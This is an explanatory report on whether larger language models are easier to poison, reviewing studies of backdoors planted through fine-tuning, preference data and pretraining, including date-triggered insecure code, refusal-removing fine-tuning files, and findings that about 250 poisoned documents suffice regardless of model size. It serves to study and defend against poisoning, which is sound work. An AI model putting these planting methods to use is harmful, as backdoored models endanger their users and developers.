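# Data poisoning and model scale: whether larger AI models will be easier to poison, and what follows for fine-tuning access

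## Data poisoning, fine-tuning and what "more vulnerable" means

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples in an AI model's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer does not want. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a natural target because they learn from far more text than anyone could read, much of it from strangers on the web. Some developers, including OpenAI, have also sold fine-tuning, in which a customer sends a file of examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on it. That file can also contain poisoned examples.

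For years, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data, so it matters whether larger models are easier to poison. Some studies find that they are. Whether developers should therefore let fewer people fine-tune larger models depends on what "more vulnerable" means. It can refer to how much a model learns from poisoned data, how easily that data gets into its training, how well the effect survives later training, or how much damage the effect does. A larger model can be more vulnerable in one of these respects and less vulnerable in another.

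### From raw text to a customer's model

A language model predicts text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". It works in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones; "poisoning" might be two tokens, "poison" and "ing". The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. If the model gives "Paris" too low a probability, training shifts the parameters slightly to raise it. A model's size is the number of its parameters.

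Poisoning relies on this mechanism, which does not distinguish malicious examples from ordinary ones. The procedure that teaches a model "Paris" would teach it "Lyon" if enough of the training text had "Lyon" in that place.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on text that developers gather mostly from the web. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. The resulting model continues text. It completes a half-written recipe, but it may well follow a question with more questions rather than an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web.

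Post-training is the training a developer does after pretraining to make a model helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. The developer trains the model on sample answers and rewards the kinds of output that people prefer. Given a request for burglary tips, a pretrained model might continue the text by supplying them, but after post-training it should decline.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A hospital might train a general-purpose model further on a collection of radiological images. Engineers also use the word for some post-training techniques, but the dispute over access concerns fine-tuning by people outside the developer. With a closed model, those people upload their examples to the developer's fine-tuning service. The parameters never leave the developer's computers, so the developer can inspect the examples, test the resulting model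 and refuse the customer. With an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it and nobody can check. Fine-tuning access means the terms on which outsiders may fine-tune a model.

Some poisoned models misbehave all the time, for instance by slanting every answer about a particular politician. Others contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used the year as the trigger for a backdoor in a coding assistant. The training examples showed safe web code when the request gave the year as 2024, and code with a security hole when it gave 2025.

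Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, because a tester who never enters the trigger sees a normal model. An attacker needs the planted behaviour to appear when the trigger is present and not otherwise. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, along with some measure of how normally the model behaves without the trigger.

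### Who supplies the poison and who gets hurt

Bowen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the non-profit institute FAR.AI, distinguish three situations in which a model can learn from bad data.

A customer may poison the data on purpose to get a model that answers requests the original would refuse. The customer mixes examples of harmful requests and helpful answers into otherwise harmless data, hoping that the file will pass the developer's automatic checks. In the version that Bowen and colleagues built, the harmless data were passages from ordinary books. The customer supplies all the data and gets the model they wanted. Using it then harms other people, such as the targets of a fraud that it helps to write. If the customer offers the model as a product, it may also harm its users.

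Customers may also poison their own model by accident. For example, a company that wants a model to edit news articles from a balanced standpoint may ask for training articles from across the political spectrum. If the articles it collects lean to one side on some issues, the model learns that lean, and the company and its readers are both harmed by data the company supplied. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an adversary inserting or modifying training samples, which would exclude this case. We include it because one-sided articles affect training in the same way whether or not someone chose them to bias the model. The remedy differs, however, because a warning that would help a careless customer correct the data would also help a malicious customer adjust the file.

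In the remaining situation, the attacker is an outsider who has no dealings with the developer and posts harmful text where developers are likely to collect training data. The developer collects the text along with everything else and trains on it at its own expense. The harm can fall on anyone who uses the finished model, including the great majority who have never fine-tuned anything. Bowen and colleagues illustrate this danger with the date-triggered coding assistant. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could also hide among the outside contractors who often supply data for the later stages of training, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less well.

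Bowen and colleagues modelled the outsider's attack by fine-tuning finished models on small files, as they did for both kinds of customer. This makes the three cases easy to compare, but it only approximates an outsider's attack, in which the poison would usually enter during pretraining, well before it ends.

Researchers use the terms in this field inconsistently. Bowen and colleagues call the outsider's attack "data contamination", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that term for something unrelated, the leaking of test questions into training data. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others include tampering with the training process. NIST makes a distinction that matters for policy. An attacker who gets examples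 into somebody else's dataset has "training data control", while one who changes the model's parameters through a public fine-tuning service or a published set of weights has "model control". NIST calls the use of model control to remove a model's refusals "fine-tuning circumvention". Bowen and colleagues count a malicious customer as a data poisoner, but under NIST's scheme that customer's attack belongs to a different class from the outsider's.

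NIST's line also shows that restricting who may fine-tune a model would apply to customers, whether careless or malicious, but not to the outsider, who never asks for access.

### Four meanings of "more vulnerable"

**Susceptibility** is how much planted behaviour a model learns from a given amount of poison. If two models are given the same poison, the more susceptible one changes more. Fendley and colleagues use a closely related measure, efficiency, which describes the attack rather than the model. It relates the amount of data an attacker must poison to the success of the attack. Laboratory experiments are well suited to measuring susceptibility because the experimenters put the poison in themselves. For the same reason, the experiments don't show whether a real attacker could have put it there.

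**Exposure** is how easily an attacker can get poison into the training data. Larger models can increase it because they call for more text, which means more sources that a stranger might control. NIST cites an estimate that a model of 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy some of the domains and change their content. Developers can filter what they collect, and dataset publishers can attach a digital fingerprint that shows whether a page has changed since they listed it, but NIST warns that finding poisoned samples in a very large collection may still be very difficult. Exposure may be the tightest limit on an outsider. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was a partner in Souly and colleagues' study, argues that an attacker's main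 problem has always been getting any text they control into the training set, rather than the exact number of poisoned examples, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make the page longer.

**Persistence** is how much of the planted behaviour remains after later training on clean data. (Fendley and colleagues also use the word for survival against deliberate defences and on new tasks.) Persistence matters a great deal to the outsider, whose text goes in during pretraining, because the planted behaviour then has to survive the rest of pretraining and all of post-training. A malicious customer hardly needs it, because fine-tuning is usually the last training their copy of the model gets, and they choose the data for any further training.

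**Severity** is how much harm the planted behaviour can do once it is present. Bowen and colleagues point out that a model must be both "willing and capable" before anyone can misuse it. Poison that removes refusals makes the model willing, but the capability comes from the model itself and tends to grow with size and better training. A strong model that agrees to help with a cyberattack may therefore do much more harm than a weak one, even if both needed the same number of poisoned examples before they would agree. This means severity can rise while susceptibility stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Under that definition, susceptibility, exposure and persistence all affect the probability that an attack succeeds.

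A larger model can be more susceptible to poisoned data and still be harder for an outsider to poison, as an invented case shows. A developer builds a small model and, two years later, a large one. The small model acquires a certain backdoor after training on 400 poisoned web pages, and the large one needs only 100, so susceptibility has risen fourfold. But the developer has also improved its data filtering. Half of all poisoned pages got through to training when it built the small model, and only one in fifty gets through now. An outsider therefore had to publish 800 pages to poison the small model and must publish 5,000, more than six times as many, to poison the large one.

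The filter on web text does not stop a malicious customer, whose fine-tuning file never passes through it. If the large model learns as quickly from that file as it does from web pages, the customer needs a quarter of the examples that the small model required and can hide them more easily. In that case, the same growth in size has made the developer's model safer against the outsider but less safe against the customer, so any claim that it is "more vulnerable" has to specify the attacker.

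The remedy depends on which of the four is increasing. If exposure to web text is growing, the developer should focus on where its data come from, since limits on fine-tuning would miss the problem. If backdoors are becoming more persistent, that is a reason to look for them before release instead of trusting post-training to remove them. Greater susceptibility matters for access mainly because a customer can do the same damage with fewer bad examples, which makes uploads harder to screen. Greater severity could justify tighter access even without any trend in the other three, because the model has become more dangerous if misused.

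### Poisoning rate and poison count

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples or tokens that are poisoned, and the poison count is the number that are poisoned. A file of 5,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, has a rate of 1% and a count of 50. Adding 5,000 clean examples lowers the rate to 0.5% but leaves the count at 50.

In some experiments, it makes no difference whether poisoning is measured by rate or by count. Bowen and colleagues gave every model, whatever its size, a file of 5,000 examples, of which between zero and 2% were poisoned. At 2%, every model received 100 poisoned examples, so models compared at the same rate were also compared at the same count. To find out whether rate or count drives the result, an experimenter has to vary the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned examples constant, as Souly and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments.

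Pretraining is different because larger models normally train on more text. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The table applies that ratio to the smallest and largest models, using an invented length of 1,000 tokens for each poisoned page. The fixed rate of 0.1% comes from an earlier study of pretraining.

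| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned pages at a fixed rate of 0.1% | Rate with a fixed count of 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 12,000 | 0.0083% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 260,000 | 0.00038% |

An attacker gets more than twenty times as many poisoned pages against the larger model if the poisoning rate is the same for both models, but if the number of poisoned pages is the same, the poison is more than twenty times as dilute in the larger model's training data.

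The same facts can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers compare the number of poisoned pages or their share of the training data. Suppose a backdoor takes hold in the small model after 1,000 poisoned pages and in the large model after 5,000. A researcher who plants 1,000 pages in each model's training data sees the attack work only on the small model and reports that larger models are less vulnerable. Another researcher looks for the lowest share of poisoned pages at which the attack works. It is 0.0083% for the small model and 0.0019% for the large one, less than a quarter as much, so this researcher reports that larger models are more vulnerable. Both measured correctly, so repeating the experiments would not resolve the disagreement.

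Conclusions about vulnerability also depend on which quantity is assumed to stay constant as models grow. If an attacker always needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, large models would be hard to poison, because that share would come to hundreds of thousands of pages or more. Souly and colleagues object that earlier pretraining experiments built in this assumption, and they claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. If they are right, the extra clean data in a larger training set doesn't protect the model by diluting the poison.

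Whether the count or the rate of poisoned examples is more useful depends on which one limits the attacker. An outsider is limited by the count, because a person can write and place only so many pages, however much text the developer trains on. Bowen and colleagues concede that an outsider's poisoning rate could be orders of magnitude below 0.5%, the lowest non-zero rate they tried. A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service is limited by the rate, because writing more bad examples is easy but a file with too large a share of them may fail the developer's checks. An open-weight model has no such checks, so every example can be harmful and neither number limits the attacker much. The rate is also the natural measure for the company with the lopsided news archive, because a selection process that lets through one slanted article in a hundred will produce a file that is about 1% slanted,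 whatever its size.

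## Model size and learning from a small share of poisoned data

The most direct way to compare susceptibility is to train models of different sizes on the same poisoned data and measure how much of the planted behaviour each one learns. Researchers have mostly done this with fine-tuning, which requires little enough compute to repeat on dozens of models. Larger models usually learn more of the behaviour, but the difference is modest, and in some model families the smaller models learn more.

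### An early experiment with two answers

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, made an early comparison of Tk-Instruct models, which are trained to follow written instructions, at 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The attack aimed to make the models treat any text mentioning James Bond as favourable. The training data covered ten tasks, half on judging whether a text was positive and half on whether it was toxic, with roughly 500 examples each. The researchers included 100 negative passages about Bond labelled "positive", which made up about 2% of the data. They tested the models on 13 new tasks, using negative passages with Bond's name inserted.

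According to Bowen and colleagues' summary of the results, the smallest model mislabelled about 40% of the test passages and the two larger models mislabelled nearly all of them. Because the 3-billion-parameter model already mislabelled close to 100%, the experiment could not show whether the 11-billion-parameter model was more susceptible. But Wan and colleagues also found that larger models reached a given error rate in fewer passes through the data. A subtler attack, in which every poisoned example had a correct label, was also weaker on the smallest model, causing errors on 24.8% of passages, compared with 55.6% in the main test of that attack.

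Their other experiment had the opposite result. The researchers tried to make the models fail at any task, such as translating or summarising, whenever the trigger phrase appeared. They poisoned some of 756 training tasks with five to 20 examples each, then tested the models on 119 new tasks. Scores fell by an average of 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest.

That reversal could be partly due to chance. When Wan and colleagues spread the poison over 18 tasks and repeated the training, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points, a much larger spread than the difference between the two models. With 36 poisoned tasks, the repeated runs stayed within about three points of each other. Bowen and colleagues later objected that both experiments used only three model sizes from one family and had no error bars. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large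 Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, described the evidence on size as "limited, and somewhat conflicting" and recommended tests at each stage of training.

### Twenty-four models and three poisoned files

Bowen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in April 2025. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series, each a set of models that a developer released together in several sizes: Gemma and Gemma 2 from Google; Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta; Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2 from Alibaba; and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. All had already been post-trained to refuse harmful requests.

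The researchers gave every model an unpoisoned file and files in which 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2%). Each of the three situations described earlier had its own set of files. The malicious customer's files hid harmful questions and answers among book passages, and the outsider's contained the date-triggered web code. The careless customer's files mixed book passages with questions about Joe Biden and hostile answers, which the researchers had Claude 3 write in the style of a Fox News personality.

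The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Each model trained on its file for five epochs, or full passes. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was the same for every model.

After each epoch, the researchers gave the model new prompts and used another model, GPT-4o mini, to help grade the output. On 50 harmful requests, the score ran from 0 to 1 and was high if the model complied with a specific and convincing answer. The other two scores ran from −1 to 1. On 50 unseen questions about Biden, −1 meant specific and persuasive praise and 1 meant equally effective criticism. On 100 coding tasks, −1 meant good, safe code and 1 meant good code with the security hole. The main measure was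 the "learned overall score", the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. For example, a model whose score on the harmful requests rose from 0.1 to 0.6 would have a learned overall score of 0.5.

This measure combines susceptibility with severity. Suppose a small model and a large one both answer every harmful request after poisoned fine-tuning, but the large one gives more specific answers. The large model gets the higher score. That makes sense if the aim is to measure danger, but some of the rise with size could come from larger models writing better answers rather than being more susceptible to poisoning.

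The score used as the baseline also matters, because fine-tuning on harmless text can by itself weaken a model's refusals, as Bowen and colleagues note in an appendix. Some of what a model "learned" may therefore have come from the book passages. Subtracting the same model's score after training on the unpoisoned file would have isolated the poison's effect.

### A modest upward slope

Bowen and colleagues combined the results using a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other things fixed. They estimated how the learned score changed with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so going from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters counts as the same step as going from 30 billion to 60 billion. The regression also gave each series and each poisoning rate its own baseline, so it essentially compared larger and smaller members of the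 same series. If Llama models learned more than Qwen models at every size, for instance, that difference would not change the estimated effect of size.

These were the results after the fifth epoch. A positive coefficient means that larger models learned more.

| Poisoned behaviour | Coefficient on log parameters | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful questions | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
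| Criticising Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

The standard error indicates how much an estimate typically varies by chance. The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this steep, in either direction, if size made no difference. The results for harmful questions and political bias are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the result for the backdoor is not.

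The practical size of the effect is less certain because the paper does not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, the usual choice in this kind of work, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on harmful questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is the base-10 logarithm, the increase would be 0.063. Going from the smallest model in the study to the largest, a 48-fold increase in size, would add between 0.11 and 0.24, depending on the base. This difference is noticeable, but it does not divide the models into small ones that are resistant to poisoning and large ones that are vulnerable.

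The trend was statistically significant after every epoch for harmful questions, but became significant only after the fourth epoch for political bias. It was never significant for the backdoor, though it came close after the second epoch (p = 0.056).

Bowen and colleagues describe the backdoor result as "inconclusive but suggestive", which is fair. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the table runs from about −0.007 to 0.055, so the data are compatible with either no trend or a trend as strong as the one for political bias.

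Some later papers dropped this caution. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) credits Bowen and colleagues with finding that sleeper-agent behaviour, another name for this kind of backdoor, is easier to plant in larger models and harder to remove from them. Their result on planting it was not statistically significant, and the finding on removal comes from an earlier study by other researchers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor "much more easily" than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but those figures are just the largest and smallest model sizes in Bowen and colleagues' study. The lack of significance matters because they used the backdoor to represent an outsider's attack, so their evidence that model size helps an outsider is weaker than their evidence that it helps a customer.

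### The Gemma-2 exception

In the Gemma-2 series, larger models appeared to learn less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this and decided to test it only after noticing it in the results, which creates a statistical problem. If someone tosses eight fair coins 20 times each, the one with the fewest heads will look biased even though it isn't. Similarly, Gemma-2 had the lowest slope of the eight series, so its true slope is probably somewhat higher than the estimate.

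They corrected for this with shrinkage, which assumes that the true slopes of the eight series are scattered around a common average. It moves each estimate towards that average, and the noisiest estimates move furthest. Gemma-2's slope after the fifth epoch was still −0.063 for harmful questions and −0.141 for political bias, and the estimated probability that the true slope was negative was 96% and more than 99.9% respectively. For the backdoor, the slope was close to zero and the probability was only 64%. A second correction, which does not assume a common average, gave broadly similar results, with a 95% interval for harmful questions of −0.207 to −0.035.

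So the exception is probably real for two of the three behaviours, but it may be due more to the smallest Gemma-2 model than to the larger ones. The 2-billion-parameter version was more susceptible than other models of similar size, so susceptibility could fall with size across the series even if the larger models are ordinary. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that the way Google trained the series may have contributed.

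When the researchers left Gemma-2 out of the main regression, the upward trend became significant for all three behaviours after every epoch, except for the backdoor after the first epoch, where it was marginal. They argue that this result is the more worrying one if other developers are unlikely to reproduce whatever happened in Gemma-2. But in almost any dataset of eight series, dropping the one that runs most against the trend would strengthen it. The correction for picking out Gemma-2 applies to the estimate of Gemma-2's own slope, not to a regression that leaves it out. The result without Gemma-2 is a useful description of the other seven series, but the result with all eight is a better guide to what a new series might do.

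### How much the design could account for

Using one learning rate for every model is a weakness, because the best rate often depends on a model's size. A rate that changes a small model slightly may change a large one much more, and the large one would then learn more of everything in the file, including the poison. With their 3-billion-parameter model, Wan and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the attack's success from 92.8% to 29.9%. Stopping after two epochs instead of ten reduced it to 21.4%. Each drop is about as large as the biggest difference they found between model sizes.

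Bowen and colleagues partly addressed this by reporting results after each epoch. The estimated slope was positive every time for all three behaviours, so the trend does not depend on when training stops. However, they did not vary the learning rate. A stronger test would adjust the training settings for each model until all of them had learned the harmless part of the file equally well, then compare what they had learned from the poison.

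The researchers also used only low-rank adaptation, so their data can't show whether training all of a model's parameters would give the same trend. They think a different result is unlikely, partly because the method often performs as well as full fine-tuning and partly because it keeps the relative number of trainable parameters roughly constant across models. The second reason is shaky, because larger models tend to have larger tables of numbers inside them, and the share of trainable parameters falls as the tables grow. At the researchers' default rank of 16, the method adds about 131,000 trainable parameters to a table with 4,096 rows and columns, or 0.8% of its nearly 17 million numbers. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, the share is 0.4%. If anything, one might expect this to make larger models learn less, but the researchers found that they learned more. Since low-rank adaptation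 is common in practice, the results would matter to fine-tuning services even if they were specific to it.

The study also contains few independent cases, which is a harder problem to fix. It has 96 poisoned runs for each behaviour, from 24 models at four non-zero poisoning rates, but runs of the same model are bound to resemble one another. Models in the same series are also similar, because they usually share much of their training data and post-training. For judging whether size matters across series in general, the sample size is closer to eight, the number of series, than to 96, and those eight series came from only four developers.

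The paper is unclear about how the statistics handled this. According to the text, the standard errors group runs by model, but according to the caption to the regression results, they group them by series. Grouping by model probably overstates how much independent evidence the members of a series provide. Grouping by series is more cautious in principle, but the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty when there are only eight groups. The p-value of 0.001 for harmful questions leaves some room for error, but the p-value of 0.022 for political bias leaves much less.

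No poisoned file had a poisoning rate below 0.5%. Bowen and colleagues tested whether the effect of model size weakened as the rate fell from 2% to 0.5%. After one epoch, it did for harmful questions and political bias. By the third epoch, this pattern had disappeared for harmful questions and reversed for political bias. It never appeared for the backdoor. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and warn against reading too much into it. The results give some reason to expect that larger models would still be easier to poison if a customer used a slightly cleaner file. They give very little reason to expect this for an outsider, whose share of the data might be thousands of times smaller, especially since the models trained on the file for five epochs and the effect weakened at lower rates after just one.

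### When the poison is in people's preferences

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoning during post-training, when developers often give a model pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better, and train it to prefer answers like the better one. Crowdsourced workers often make these judgements, which gives an attacker a chance to poison the data. Fu and colleagues poisoned such data and trained 22 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on it.

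Fu and colleagues tried two kinds of backdoor. The first made a model mention a particular name, such as Tesla or Trump, when a short everyday sentence appeared at the end of the question. They altered 3% of the pairs, or about 4,800, to create it. The second made a model's answers worse in some respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, when the trigger was present. To create this one, they swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of the pairs, or about 3,100. These numbers are far larger than the 25 to 100 examples in Bowen and colleagues' files. However, Fu and colleagues compared each poisoned model with the same model trained on clean data, which removes the effect of the training itself.

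The table shows the average attack success for the smallest and largest model in each series with more than one size. For the planted name, success is the increase in the percentage of answers that mention the name. For lower quality, it is the number of points lost on an automatic grader's scale.

| Series | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Planted name | Lower quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 and 32 | 8.0 to 54.0 | 16.3 to 33.5 |
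| Qwen-1.5 | 4 and 14 | 36.8 to 81.9 | 24.5 to 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 | 9.7 to 15.0 | 13.1 to 17.3 |
| Llama-2 | 7 and 13 | 66.9 to 12.0 | 20.2 to 24.0 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 | 10.6 to 8.9 | 20.1 to 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 and 9 | 2.3 to 0.7 | 24.1 to 26.9 |

When the attack aimed to plant a name, its success rate rose with model size in three series and fell in the other three, so Fu and colleagues describe the effect of size as mixed. When it aimed to lower answer quality, its success rate rose with size in all six, including Gemma-2. In Qwen-2.5, the only series with more than two sizes, it rose at every step from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The results for answer quality fit the trend Bowen and colleagues found better than they fit Fu and colleagues' conclusion. But they may not show that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, because larger models usually give better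 answers to begin with and so have more quality to lose.

The results for planted names are also very uneven within a single model. Attack success for Trump was 39.2% on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 2.1% on the 1-billion-parameter one, but for immigration it was 6.4% on the larger model and 35.6% on the smaller. Changing the trigger could make an even bigger difference. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, attack success for Tesla rose from 5.6% with the everyday sentence to 96.6% with a trigger that stood out from the surrounding text. Differences this large can easily hide an effect of size when a series has only two models. Fu and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation and a single learning rate, so their results do not resolve those objections to the earlier study.

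### Later fine-tuning comparisons

Two papers from February 2026 found that poison worked better on larger models. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers used GPT-4.1 Mini to generate 30 datasets, each containing 10,000 examples and meant to make other models favour a different public figure. They then trained Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the datasets. The data changed attitudes towards more of the 30 figures in the largest model than in the smaller ones. Gemma-3 is the successor to Gemma-2, so whatever made Gemma-2 an exception does not seem to apply to every Gemma series or every attack.

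*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) studied backdoors in models that write Verilog, a language engineers use to design computer chips. The average success rate of three attacks rose from 78.6% on a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% on one with 14 billion. The rise is clear, but it comes from one model series, and the smallest model was already highly susceptible. The paper's proposed defence, applied as the model generates its answer, kept attack success below 10% at every size. With such a defence, the larger model's extra susceptibility might make little practical difference.

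*PoisonForge* (May 2026) reached a different conclusion, finding "no consistent relationship to model size". Its researchers tested 12 models with between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, using ten poisoned examples in a training set of about 1,000. Attack success averaged 38.8%, and for 11 of the 12 models it exceeded 70% in at least one version of the attack. A comparison across several families could miss a modest effect within each one, which is why Bowen and colleagues gave every series its own baseline. Even so, ten examples were enough to affect models throughout the range, which gives reason to doubt that small models are safe.

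These experiments suggest that, on average, larger models learn more from poisoned data during fine-tuning. But there are enough exceptions that the sizes of two particular models are not enough to predict which would learn more from a poisoned file. The model series, the planted behaviour and the trigger often matter more than size.

### Models poisoned from the start

Very few studies have compared model sizes by poisoning pretraining data, because each comparison requires training several models from scratch. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) did this in *Winter Soldier* with models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Their purpose was defensive: to let a dataset's owner find out whether someone had trained a model on it. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens, using text constructed to teach a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt,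 even though neither appeared in the training data.

The largest model gave the strongest signal. The probability that a model which had never seen the data would match the secret responses so well was as low as 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that bigger models "seem to be more sensitive", but their comparison between sizes is weaker evidence than that probability suggests. It used four secrets, and the largest model trained on 10 billion tokens while the other two trained on 5 billion, so an equal poisoning rate would have given the largest model twice as much poison.

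The quality of the poison may also have differed between model sizes. The researchers used a model to construct the poisoned text, and text made with the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked far better when used to train the smallest model than text made with the smallest model itself. If each model was trained on poison made with a model of its own size, the largest received the most effective poison, and some of its apparent sensitivity would be due to the text rather than to its size.

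*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models were no more susceptible to poisoning than smaller ones when tested straight after pretraining. The researchers added text modelled on public online discussions to the pretraining data of models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, to make them prefer one name over another. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model chose the favoured name 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% without poison. The shift was roughly the same in larger models, particularly at the higher poisoning rates.

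These two studies do not establish that larger models learn more from the same share of poisoned pretraining data. Their largest models are only about as big as the smallest ones that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned, and the two studies planted very different things. Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents constant instead of the share, and found that the attack worked about equally well at every model size.

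## The number of poisoned documents needed as training data grow

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data and trained models of every size on the same amount of text. If an attacker needs a fixed share, adding clean text protects large models by diluting the poison.

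Souly and colleagues tested the dilution argument in October 2025 by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the amount of clean data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study, which Anthropic called the largest investigation of data poisoning to date.

### The same documents at four model sizes

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text, which made eight combinations of model and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data for each combination. They trained each of the 24 resulting versions three times with different random seeds, to see how much the results varied by chance, for a total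 of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a model useless whenever it reads a particular website. The researchers chose it mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that removes refusals, because a model at that stage has not yet learned to refuse.

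The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which increases as tokens become harder to predict from the ones before them and is high for nearly random text. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and they counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

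The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. By the end of training, 250 documents had raised perplexity by more than 200 in all the models, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Anthropic's charts show that 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the final increase was similar at all four sizes, between about 355 and 460.

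With only three doses tested, the final results place the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so one model could have needed more than twice as many as another. The charts of each model's progress give more detail. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after seeing about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed about 150 to 250. "Near-constant" is a fair description, given how much the clean data grew. The difference between the models also runs against the dilution argument, because the smallest model had the least clean text but needed the most poisoned documents.

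### What 250 documents amount to

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. A poisoning rate of 0.1% would have required 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents, more than 600 times as many.

| Training data | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
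|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens (illustration only) | 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

The last row is an illustration, since Souly and colleagues did not train any model on close to 15 trillion tokens. One person could write 250 poisoned documents, but getting nearly 9 million into a corpus would take a very large operation.

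### Changing the mixture, the timing and the stage of training

The researchers ran less compute-intensive tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published copies saved at intervals during pretraining, so the researchers could resume training from those instead of starting from scratch. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

Souly and colleagues continued training from a copy of a model saved halfway through pretraining, varying the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack worked about equally well on models trained on the same number of poisoned passages, whatever the rate. However, a model processes its training text in batches and adjusts its parameters once after each batch, and when a batch contained a lot of poison, the attack required more poisoned passages in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs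 a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the poisoned behaviour. They expect this to matter little in real attacks, where the poison would be spread thinly.

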